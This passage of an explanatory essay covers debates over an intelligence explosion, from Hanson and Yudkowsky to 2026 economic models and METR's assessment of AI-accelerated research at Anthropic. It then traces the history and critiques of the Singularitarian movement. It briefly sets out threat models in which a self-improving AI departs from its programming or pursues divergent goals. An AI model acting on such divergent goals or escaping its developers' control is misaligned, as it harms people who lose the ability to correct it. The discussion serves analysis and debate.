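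This argument is too general to support an explosion. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) pointed out on its blog in January 2018 that a savings account paying 1% interest also has feedback, because the interest earns interest, yet its balance grows slowly. Feedback speeds up growth, but whether growth becomes explosive depends on how strong the feedback is, which Hanson had asked Yudkowsky to estimate.

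Yudkowsky also believed that the singularity would happen "because I, personally, think I can do it". Given as much computing power as a human brain and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could produce an intelligence beyond the human level within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. When Hanson pressed him for technical analysis, Yudkowsky (1998) refused to supply equations, which left Hanson with nothing to check. Yudkowsky said that such equations had never successfully predicted the course of the human race, and that although he could fake a graph from past trends, it would be dishonest to dress up his rough models in mathematics.

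### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued again in late 2008, in blog posts that MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for a very fast rise in an AI's abilities. This time they disagreed mainly about where the growth would happen. Yudkowsky thought that one AI could improve itself until it far outstripped the rest of the world. Hanson expected many AIs, firms and people to improve one another, so that no single project would get far ahead.

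Yudkowsky's candidate for the single project was the seed AI, a program that understands and rewrites its own design. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the Gödel machine, proposed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, the strictest mathematical version of recursive self-improvement. This machine may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that the change is beneficial. The proof requirement makes each change safe to adopt but does not make useful changes easy to find.

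Hanson tested the idea with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them in secret until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. He had the right idea years before other people and a skilled team to pursue it, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. His tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools.

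Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small insights usually come from a large community of builders and users. If intelligence is like this, a lone AI would have to make all these discoveries by itself, while everyone else works on them together.

Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart's failure and the rise of human brains mainly to what he called recursivity, meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for producing more. Engelbart's case supports this reading about as well as it supports Hanson's. Engelbart's tools helped his engineers write and share documents, but they still thought with the same brains as before. A self-improving machine would redesign the part of itself that does the thinking. Nobody had built one, so there was no historical evidence of how well it would do.

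Hanson also listed factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead of its rivals. The leader gains more when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and less when rivals can copy its work. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other form on Earth, whereas the winners in farming and industry gained much smaller leads. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily between groups by then. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor but disagreed about how much they would matter for a machine that could improve itself.

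*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an explosion can come from a whole research organisation of AI systems, people, automated tests and computers, not only from one machine that rewrites itself, provided that each round of improvement adds to the organisation's capacity for the next. This is closer to how AI companies now work than a seed AI is. It also makes the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky less clear-cut, because a single large company could be both Hanson's community of small improvers and Yudkowsky's runaway leader.

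### How quickly the gains run out

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky asked for the formal treatment he had refused to give in 1998. He wanted each side to state how large it thought the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" were, so that historical evidence could rule out some answers. He returned to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to in the next round. He wrote that he did not mean the comparison as an argument, since atoms are not intelligent, but it illustrates how much the timing matters.

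In the first man-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each fission caused an average of 1.0006 more (k = 1.0006), and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. This was slow enough to control because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, their number would have doubled every tenth of a second. A reaction with the same k can therefore be slow enough for people to stop or so fast that it ends before they notice it. Yudkowsky thought an AI's self-improvement could be that fast if the AI could improve its software, or get more existing hardware, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

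He set out three possible positions. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below one because each gain in performance needs an exponentially larger investment. If an AI's return is the natural logarithm of the work it puts in, 1,000 units of work return about 6.91 units. Reinvesting those units raises the return only to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In an "intelligence combustion", a view he attributed to Hanson without Hanson's confirmation, k is slightly above one. AIs gradually take over more of the world's mental work and economic growth accelerates, with the economy perhaps doubling in anywhere from a month to a year. In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above one for improvements that an AI can make quickly.

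Yudkowsky based his case for the explosion largely on human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had taken for the previous step of similar importance, so large gains in intelligence do not seem to need exponentially more effort. Humans also developed farming, science and computers, but could not use them to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth curve to be much steeper than ours. The argument gives some reason to reject the idea that self-improvement would fizzle out, at least up to the human level. It is less informative about higher levels, and natural selection searches for improvements very differently from an engineer. Yudkowsky called his short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

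CITP drew the opposite lesson from computer chess. From the 1980s to 2018, the computing power available to chess programs grew exponentially, and their algorithms improved at a similar rate. Yet their Elo ratings rose in a nearly straight line. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning about 64% of the time. If designing machines is like playing chess, each doubling of intelligence adds only a fixed amount of design skill. Intelligence would then grow roughly as T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line.

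The chess evidence depends on the choice of scale. Every 100 Elo points multiply a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. The same record shows diminishing returns when measured in Elo and constant percentage growth when measured in odds. Neither measure shows how useful extra intelligence is for designing machines. The proportionality thesis has the same problem, because nobody has a scale on which one mind is 10% more intelligent than another in the sense the argument requires. CITP's post does rebut Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since it describes a believable world in which every machine designs a better one and no explosion occurs.

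The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case of this kind in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that the hypothesis relies on implausible growth assumptions, since good ideas become harder to find, a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part, and physical resources are limited. Defenders can answer, as Yudkowsky did about obstacles in general, that an intelligent system will look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, unlike a pile of uranium, which does nothing about a rod that absorbs its neutrons. How often the system would find a way is again a question about returns.

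### Economic models of AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed attempt to estimate those returns. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for abilities that become infinite in a finite time, as in Yudkowsky's four-year scenario. They test for a weaker "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or computers. They think Good was wrong to treat full automation as sufficient, because even if machines did all AI research, progress might still fail to accelerate if ideas became harder to find or some other input ran short.

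The loop in their model has three links. Research effort improves algorithmic efficiency, which is high when developers need little computing power to train a model to a given level. Better algorithms make AI models more capable. More capable models then add to the research effort. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

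(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms) > 1.

The return to research is r in the earlier calculation. Yudkowsky assumed that a computer twice as fast does exactly twice as much research. Under that assumption, the other two terms multiply to 1, so the result depends only on r.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be roughly tripling each year, which gives an r of about 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many AI benchmarks. On past data, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, each extra point must make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that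 each point has made it 9% more productive since AI coding agents appeared.

Companies have had to triple their research effort every year, by hiring people and buying chips, to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate. If each point added 15% to research effort, the seven points gained in a year would supply that tripling without more people or chips. At the current 9%, they supply a bit less than a doubling, so progress would slow if companies stopped adding people and chips. The gain per point has been rising, and the economists do not rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

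This result is sensitive to the estimates used. Besides the tripling of algorithmic efficiency, Cunningham and colleagues list several other published estimates, including a tenfold improvement each year. With that figure, the same formula gives an r of about 2.1 and a threshold of about 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. It is just as possible that the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher.

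Earlier research does not settle the value of r either. In industries from farming to semiconductors, researchers have needed ever more effort to keep progress steady, much as Hanson suspected in 1998. Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of software, including one by Eth and Davidson from 2025, also find that better algorithms alone do not speed up further discovery enough to sustain an acceleration. These findings do not rule out an explosion, because if AI supplies the extra effort, r can be above 1 even where human researchers alone would fall behind.

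Crowding may lower r further. In a standard model of innovation, which Cunningham and colleagues adapt from Jones (1995), doubling the research effort at one time multiplies its output by 2^λ, where λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for one another. A company that runs a million copies of an AI researcher would then gain much less than a millionfold increase in research. The returns parameter becomes λ/log₂ f. With f at 1.5 and λ at 0.5, r drops from 1.71 to 0.85, which is too low for a runaway.

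Experiments are another possible bottleneck, because even a very clever researcher needs computing power to run them. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing in 2024 to train the final versions of its models and the rest on experiments. A cleverer researcher could choose better experiments and need fewer of them, or might just have more experiments waiting for computing power. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra research labour can replace computing power for experiments, but their findings were inconclusive.

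The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage use a hundredth of the computing power cuts the total almost in half, and no further improvement to it can save more than the little it still uses. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making existing programs run faster, and least with new model designs, which take a lot of resources to test. Abilities that help with AI research might also improve quickly while abilities that matter to the wider economy improve slowly.

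### Signs of feedback inside AI companies

AI systems now do a large share of the work of building AI systems. In May 2026, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude had written 80% of the code the company added to its software (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This figure measures AI's share of the coding, which could rise to 100% without speeding up research if writing code was never what limited the pace of research.

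The best evidence on the pace itself comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Their main figure is based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) describes this as two years of progress in one. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

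Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data put the pace at 1.1 to 2.9 times its old level. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If that is right, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times its old level without AI, rather than about 1.9.

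When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate would expect one developer to pull away from its rivals, but the difference doesn't necessarily show that Anthropic is doing so.

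Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown other developers how to go faster. Hanson had expected leaks of such details to keep competitors close together, so a leader that keeps its methods secret weakens one of his reasons for expecting a shared takeoff. Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

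Anthropic publicly claimed less than METR found. In August 2026 it said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in that version. The two accounts therefore differ mostly in how they describe a number very close to two. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

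Staff estimates suggest a much larger effect. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and had warned that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

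OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the people on their team (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Someone willing to make that trade values the agents about as much as having two-thirds more colleagues. If the agents had made a team twelve times as productive, its members should be willing to give up far more. The two companies use different models and asked different questions, but the comparison is a reason to distrust the figure of twelve.

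Individual productivity can rise much more than the overall pace of AI progress. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance directly speeds up only the research work, not the supply of chips or data, and that research itself has steep diminishing returns. If the overall pace has doubled, AI must therefore have made the research work far more than twice as fast. Linch takes this as a sign that AI is already more powerful than the doubling suggests. By the same reasoning, another doubling would be harder to get than the last, unless AI models improve quickly enough to compensate.

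METR reported no evidence of significant bottlenecks so far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads this as showing that there are none, and says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But a single change of pace is consistent with several futures. The pace could keep rising, as it would with r well above 1, or it could settle at twice the old rate once companies have automated the easiest tasks. Anthropic was also still adding computing power during the year METR studied, so its record does not show what would happen if AI had to sustain the acceleration by itself.

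People still do important parts of the work. OpenAI estimates that from March to October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models to users. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no AI system that a company has disclosed sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. If people keep choosing what to work on, that step may never get faster. If AI takes it over too, the pace will depend on how quickly ideas become harder to find and how long experiments take to run.

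## What it meant to be a Singularitarian

Mark Plus coined "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who accepted the argument for an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky later redefined the word to exclude people who accepted the argument but did nothing about it.

### From believer to activist

Mark Plus, originally Mark Potts, was one of several Extropians who gave themselves cheerful new names. The Observer (1995) mentioned him alongside Max More, born Max O'Connor. An Extropian dictionary, reposted online as *Lexicon of Terms*, credits Plus with coining several words in August 1991, including one for putting off arranging to have one's body frozen and another for recovering from belief in a God.

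Sources word Plus's definition of "Singularitarian" differently. The dictionary has "one who believes the concept of a Singularity". Yudkowsky gives the older definition, which he says was not his, as someone who "advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity". Neither wording is certain to be Plus's own. The dictionary entry was written at least ten years after he coined the word, because More (2001), posting an updated version that December, listed "singularitarian" among the obvious terms he had still to add. Advocating an idea takes a little more than believing it, but both definitions concern a person's attitude to an idea, so someone could meet either without doing anything to bring the Singularity about.

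Yudkowsky redefined a Singularitarian as someone who "acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". He took "-arian" to mean an active supporter rather than a believer, and "Singularity" to mean the event rather than the idea of it. He had wanted for some time to separate the subject from the people who talked about it. In November 1996, when the Extropians' list was discussing a form letter, he advised against using the word "Extropian" unless necessary, since "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon".

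In the first draft of *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky tried to write tests exact enough to apply even to an AI that was a Singularitarian, but he had to qualify most of them so heavily that they were no longer interesting. In the later version, only four principles define a Singularitarian. The other five describe opinions that most members held but any member could reject. He hoped the list would hold the community together and let people say "Singularitarians think" with some accuracy. Worley's FAQ gave the principles less weight, describing them as "just his ideas about how Singularitarians should be".

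The surviving text is dated 1 January 2000, but Yudkowsky revised it on 19 April 2001, having told the Extropians' list in October 2000 that the principles needed revision. It therefore mixes views from different stages of his thinking. In one passage he hopes that things will pick up "with the creation of the Singularity Institute", so he probably wrote it before July 2000. In another he says that the invention of Friendly AI, his term for an AI designed to be and stay benevolent, has complicated his earlier confidence that a superintelligence would be ethical. A sentence in this version is poor evidence of what he believed in January 2000 unless it also appears in an earlier copy.

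### The four definitional principles

The principle called Singularity is the vaguest of the four. Yudkowsky accepted almost any picture of the event and was more interested in how the picture affects the person who holds it. He wrote that someone who tries to imagine the most intelligent being possible starts to imitate it and learns to notice which parts of their own personality are merely human habits. The principle describes a state of mind, and it is hard to see how any supporter of the singularity could fail to meet it.

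Activism was much more demanding. A Singularitarian had to treat the singularity as a major goal, one that led to new plans. Yudkowsky roughly scored helping when a chance happened to come up as 25%, looking for chances as 50%, and planning and creating them as 80%. He immediately softened the requirement by admitting that, for the moment, a member's activism might consist of waiting for something to do, though the member still had to be willing to act.

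Under the principle of Ultratechnology, the singularity must be a natural event that people bring about by technical means. Yudkowsky's test was whether you do something by pressing a button, which makes it technology, or by chanting a spell, which makes it magic. The principle also excludes a singularity that will happen whatever anybody does, or that must happen because history has a moral purpose. People could not reach greater-than-human intelligence by adopting a wiser philosophy either, because he required some improvement in the hardware that does the thinking. He wanted to be strict about this because he expected "a lot of loonies" to turn up if the group became well known.

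The fourth principle, Globalism, requires a singularity for everyone. Yudkowsky compared the word "Singularitarian" with "libertarian". Someone who wants liberty only for himself is not a libertarian, because he could just as well support a dictatorship with himself as dictator. Similarly, someone who wants a private singularity is not a Singularitarian. A Singularitarian's motives may be entirely selfish, and she may be "in it for the godhood", as long as she believes that godhood is available to everyone else too.

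He had a practical reason for making this part of the definition. He thought people might well hijack the idea for the benefit of a chosen few, and that outsiders would then call Singularitarians Nazis and be right. The worry dates back to at least 1996. *Lexicon of Terms* includes a joke word from that year for the "mistaken idea" that the singularity would wipe out everyone except transhumanists, and that some transhumanists would be pleased.

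Globalism guarantees only that Singularitarians share the fate of other people. Someone who expects the singularity to exterminate humanity can still be a Singularitarian if she expects to die too. So can someone who thinks the first group to build an AI will control the universe, if she would let a fellow Singularitarian build it. Yudkowsky doubted that any group could keep the benefits for itself. He thought forces on that scale would affect all humans alike, whatever their differences, like a tidal wave crossing a pond. This was a guess about what a superintelligence would do, and it may be wrong if one can be designed to obey its owners.

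### Independence

The principle of Independence is that each Singularitarian should regard the singularity as a personal goal. If all the others died in a "tragic trucking accident", the last one would carry on, since she had never needed their permission or encouragement. Yudkowsky called the principle descriptive and warned that it might reflect his own philosophy more than the group's.

Yudkowsky explained the principle with three imaginary members. Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol can program. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. In Yudkowsky's account, Alice is using Bob to reach her own goal, and Carol is using him so that she can spend more time writing AIs. He denied that Alice is Bob's patron, or that Bob may expect gratitude and obedience from Carol. He said that "shared ulterior motives" hold the members together, and that an organisation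 is only a useful assumption in their heads.

This works as long as the three agree. If Carol decides that the program is dangerous and Bob thinks it is safe, it matters a great deal who can dismiss whom and who owns the computers. Under the principle, Carol owes Bob no obedience, but it gives her no way to stop him. Yudkowsky conceded that it remained to be seen how well the arrangement would work in practice.

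The other descriptive principles are Apotheosis, the hope of endless growth for every human being; Solidarity, the belief that a singularity is humanity's best chance of survival; Intelligence, the view that better thinking is the best guide to what is right; and Nonsuppression, the view that people should not stop others from developing technologies.

### Four people on the edge of the definition

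Suppose a woman wants to be the first person uploaded, meaning that a computer would run a copy of her mind, and expects this to give her control of everything and leave the rest of humanity behind. She satisfies Activism because she is working to create greater-than-human intelligence, and her method is technological. Yudkowsky excluded such people under Globalism and called them posthumanists. She fails that principle because she wants the control for herself. She would meet it if she still expected the first upload to take control but did not mind who it was, even though everyone else would be no better off.

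Someone who expects the Christian Armageddon can be a Singularitarian if he thinks that people will build a superintelligence by ordinary engineering and that this will trigger Armageddon. Yudkowsky asked only that he distinguish the two events in his language, mention the religious one at most once, and not let it affect the engineering. If Armageddon itself is his aim, Yudkowsky wanted him to call himself an "Armageddonist". The distinction is sensible but would be hard to apply. A person who believes that God will decide the outcome may see less need for safety work, and others could not easily tell whether his religion or his technical judgement had led him to that view.

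A forecaster who predicts a singularity and does nothing about it counted as a Singularitarian in 1991 but does not under Activism. Worley drew the same distinction. Although this looks like the clearest of the four cases, the distinction is hard to apply to members who were waiting for something to do, because they behaved exactly like the forecaster. They differed in what they would have done if an opportunity had come up, which even they may not have known.

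The hardest case to classify is a researcher who wants a safe superintelligence but would rather wait for it. The basic definition seems to include her, since she thinks creating one is desirable, any safety work she does is toward that end, and Yudkowsky explicitly allowed members to limit their advocacy to a particular kind of singularity. His other formula, acting to increase the chance of a singularity, may not include her, because waiting could make a singularity less likely but a good one more likely. For example, if people hurry, there might be a 90% chance of a singularity and a 50% chance that it goes well if it happens, which makes a 45% chance of a good one. If they wait, the chance of a singularity might fall to 70% because some other disaster could come first, but if 80% of those singularities go well, the chance of a good one is 56%.

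Most of the group would have disagreed with her. Worley rejected delay, and Solidarity recommended creating the singularity as fast as possible. But the definition of a Singularitarian did not require haste. Solidarity was a descriptive principle, and a person could reject one of those and still be a Singularitarian.

### Looser meanings

The word soon spread beyond Yudkowsky's group. *Transhuman Page*, a list of links by the computer scientist Anders Sandberg, describes a "Singularity Club" as a mutual aid society for "Transtopian Singularitarians". The larger change came in 2005 with Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian". Kurzweil uses the word for someone who understands the singularity and "has reflected on its implications for his or her own life".

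A person can meet Kurzweil's definition through thought alone. All four people in the last few paragraphs could qualify, including the forecaster who does nothing and the woman who wants to be the only upload. The definition fits Kurzweil's belief in smooth curves of progress. Someone who expects the Singularity by about 2045 whatever any one group does has more reason to prepare for it than to bring it about. Outsiders could not easily see how this differed from the original activist meaning, because Yudkowsky's institute and Kurzweil launched the Singularity Summit together in 2006. *The Singularity Wars*, a later account of the institute and Kurzweil's Singularity University, concludes that the two organisations had almost nothing in common except the word "Singularity". According to the entry on the movement on Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Yudkowsky suggested, perhaps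 jokingly, that people who kept to the activist meaning call themselves "elder Singularitarians".

The writer Zoltan Istvan reported in Slate's *Singularity, transhumanism, humanity+* (2014) that few people were willing to call themselves Singularitarians. Cannon (2016), in *4 Reasons I Don't Identify as a Singularitarian*, complained that people kept assuming he was one because he was a transhumanist who spoke enthusiastically about Moore's Law. He took the word to mean someone who advocates the idea of a technological singularity, which is almost exactly the definition Yudkowsky had tried to replace.

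The British futurist David Wood still has "singularitarian" on his business card. He explains what he means by it in Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance*, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as any human. Wood's stance comes down to seven claims:

1. Nothing magical prevents an AI from matching and surpassing human general intelligence.
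2. Nothing magical will make an AGI care whether humans flourish, and it might conclude the opposite.
3. A much more intelligent system may depart from its programming, as humans depart from the goals that evolution gave them.
4. Even if an ideal AGI would support people, the ones that people actually build may fall short of the ideal.
5. An AGI could do great harm through mistaken or divergent goals, without any malice.
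6. Nobody can rule out an early date for its arrival or be sure of a latest one.
7. The result could be dreadful, but a well-designed AGI could be wonderful.

None of these seven claims is that anyone should hasten AGI, or even build it, so a campaigner for a permanent ban could agree with them all. Wood does expect people to act on them. He argues that people should prevent the damage before an AGI exists, and he has written a separate set of "Singularity Principles" for that purpose. Yudkowsky's definition started from the belief that superintelligence was desirable, whereas Wood's starts from the belief that it is possible and that its effects depend on how people develop it. Wood's definition is easier to defend, but it makes the name less informative because it no longer separates people who want the Singularity from people who dread it.

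### The charge of religion

Critics mocked the singularity as "the rapture for nerds", a phrase from the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod. The science journalist John Horgan made the same criticism seriously in 2008, calling the singularity a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, who studies religion and technology, compared the hopes of writers such as Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both, he found people who feel out of place in a flawed world, expect a perfect one to replace it soon, and expect to live there in new and better bodies. In *Software Immortals* (2012), the philosopher Diane Proudfoot compared the promise of living on as software with the religious promise of an afterlife, and argued that it offers similar relief from the fear of death.

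Much in the texts of Yudkowsky's circle fits the two scholars' accounts, though neither was writing mainly about that circle. Worley expected "general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering". Yudkowsky wrote that he lived free of the ordinary guilt of being comfortable in a world full of misery, and that for this all "you have to do is try to help save the world". In October 2000, an Extropian told the list that she had made an older version of the Extropian Principles part of her life and found them easy to chant. Yudkowsky asked in reply what she thought of his own principles.

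Yudkowsky expected the comparison to religion and wrote the principle of Ultratechnology partly to answer it. The principle excludes spells, prophecies and fate from the explanation of how the singularity happens. This is a real difference from religion, because other people can check an engineering claim and find it false. But it does not answer Geraci, who compares what people hope for, not how they expect to get it, since people can await salvation through technology as devoutly as through prayer.

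Members had other replies. Earlier versions of the Alignment Forum entry pointed out that the movement had no authoritarian dogma, required no mystical beliefs, and offered believers no benefit that it denied to everyone else. The last point is the strongest, because in most of the traditions Geraci describes, the faithful are saved and their enemies are not, which Globalism rules out. The entry also claimed that there was no definitive text, which is hard to reconcile with *The Singularitarian Principles*, even though that document let its readers reject more than half of it. Worley added that most Singularitarians avoided the word "belief" and would admit it when they had no good answer to an objection, but this describes how they wished to behave, and he offered no evidence that they did.

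The resemblance to religion has no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is possible, but it is a reason to be careful with the judgement of people who would be saved from death if one happened in their lifetimes. This applies especially to dates, because hope could easily lead them to predict an earlier one.

### TESCREAL and eugenics

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made a harsher criticism. They placed Singularitarianism in a "bundle" of seven overlapping ideologies that they call TESCREAL. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism (a community that Yudkowsky founded to help people reason better), effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good) and longtermism (the view that effects on the distant future are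 among the most important considerations in ethics). Gebru's research institute, DAIR, states the main claim on its page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*: the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition.

Their evidence is mostly historical. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they divide modern eugenics into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who wanted people with desirable traits to have more children. The second developed around newer technologies such as genetic engineering, which promised to improve individuals directly. Transhumanism connects this history to AGI. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society soon afterwards. The other ideologies grew out of transhumanism or shared members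 with it. For example, Yudkowsky was a transhumanist on the Extropians' list, wrote the Singularitarians' principles and later founded the rationalist community.

Torres argues in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that this common origin explains the present dispute between those who want AI quickly and those who fear it will kill everyone. The most detailed reply is Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, published by *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism. Brennan accepts part of the argument, agreeing that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions the two sides share. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it causes deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. A medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would likewise notice how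 much they agree about voting and free speech.

Brennan objects that Torres treats people who share some assumptions as though they shared a creed. For example, many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes made the same objection more sharply, calling TESCREAL a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible tenets. Brennan also replies to Torres's description of TESCREALism as a secular religion, arguing that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933 and that there is nothing sinister in doing so.

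The quarrel over the label depends partly on how "Singularitarian" is defined. Brennan describes Singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium term, which is close to the 1991 meaning. By that standard, many AI researchers belong to the bundle, including some who have never heard of the movement. Yudkowsky's definition would include only a small group.

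The movement has ancestors among eugenicists, but this does not make its ideas eugenic. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, which statisticians still use. Gebru and Torres need to show that the movement inherited something objectionable. Two plausible candidates are the habit of ranking minds by intelligence and the wish to improve the human species by design, and both are easy to find in Singularitarian writing. But the first eugenicists decided which people were fit to have children, and governments enforced such decisions by sterilising people against their will. Nothing in the Principles resembles this, and Yudkowsky specifically rejected a future in which a person's fate depends on "their native intellectual talents". The eugenics charge therefore seems weak as a description of what Singularitarians wanted for other people, but stronger as a warning about a few people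 who think they know how to improve everybody.

### A share without a say

Under Globalism, everyone is meant to share in whatever happens, but they get no say in whether it happens. Yudkowsky's comparison with liberty fails here because people who gain liberty can choose not to use it, whereas nobody could opt out of an event that, as he described it, "happens to the human race".

In his FAQ, Worley told frightened readers that they might only be suffering from mild future shock, which would pass. He urged those who were honestly concerned to "refrain from trying to block our efforts" and to work on safer versions of the technology instead. He hoped that people who disliked the singularity could go on living much as before, while others were "free to transcend". They would have this choice only after the singularity, and only if it went well. Worley thought that a singularity produced at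 the time he was writing would have a high chance of going wrong. He said that Singularitarians were trying only to find people who could help, not to spread their ideas to everyone.

An irreversible event needs more agreement beforehand than past inventions did, because people may have no chance to object later. A Singularitarian could answer that inventors have never asked the world's permission. Nobody voted on the printing press or the Internet, and both changed the lives of people who had not wanted them. But neither carried a serious risk of killing everyone within days, and people could respond to their harms with new laws and customs.

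Worley's other answer was that the singularity was inevitable, so the public could affect only how safe it was. If so, a vote against it would be pointless. But the people who called it inevitable were also trying to make it happen, and Ultratechnology itself denied that it was fated. Even if somebody was bound to build a superintelligence eventually, the public would still have an interest in who did so, when, and with what goals. Nonsuppression made that interest harder to pursue, since it opposed the regulation through which non-engineers usually influence a technology.

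Independence makes it more likely that someone will start an unsafe singularity. Suppose twenty groups can each start a singularity, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that its design is safe. If every group acts on its own judgement, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg later named this problem the "unilateralist's curse". If a majority of the groups had to agree first, the danger would almost disappear, but then no member could treat the singularity as a purely personal goal.

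## The argument for bringing superintelligence about sooner

Most Singularitarians wanted a singularity soon, whether or not the public agreed. Their reasons are spread over Solidarity, Apotheosis and Nonsuppression, three of the descriptive principles that a member was free to reject. Together they make one argument:

1. Sooner or later, somebody will build either a superweapon, probably a nanotechnological one, or a superintelligence.
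2. A superintelligence can have a conscience, and a weapon cannot.
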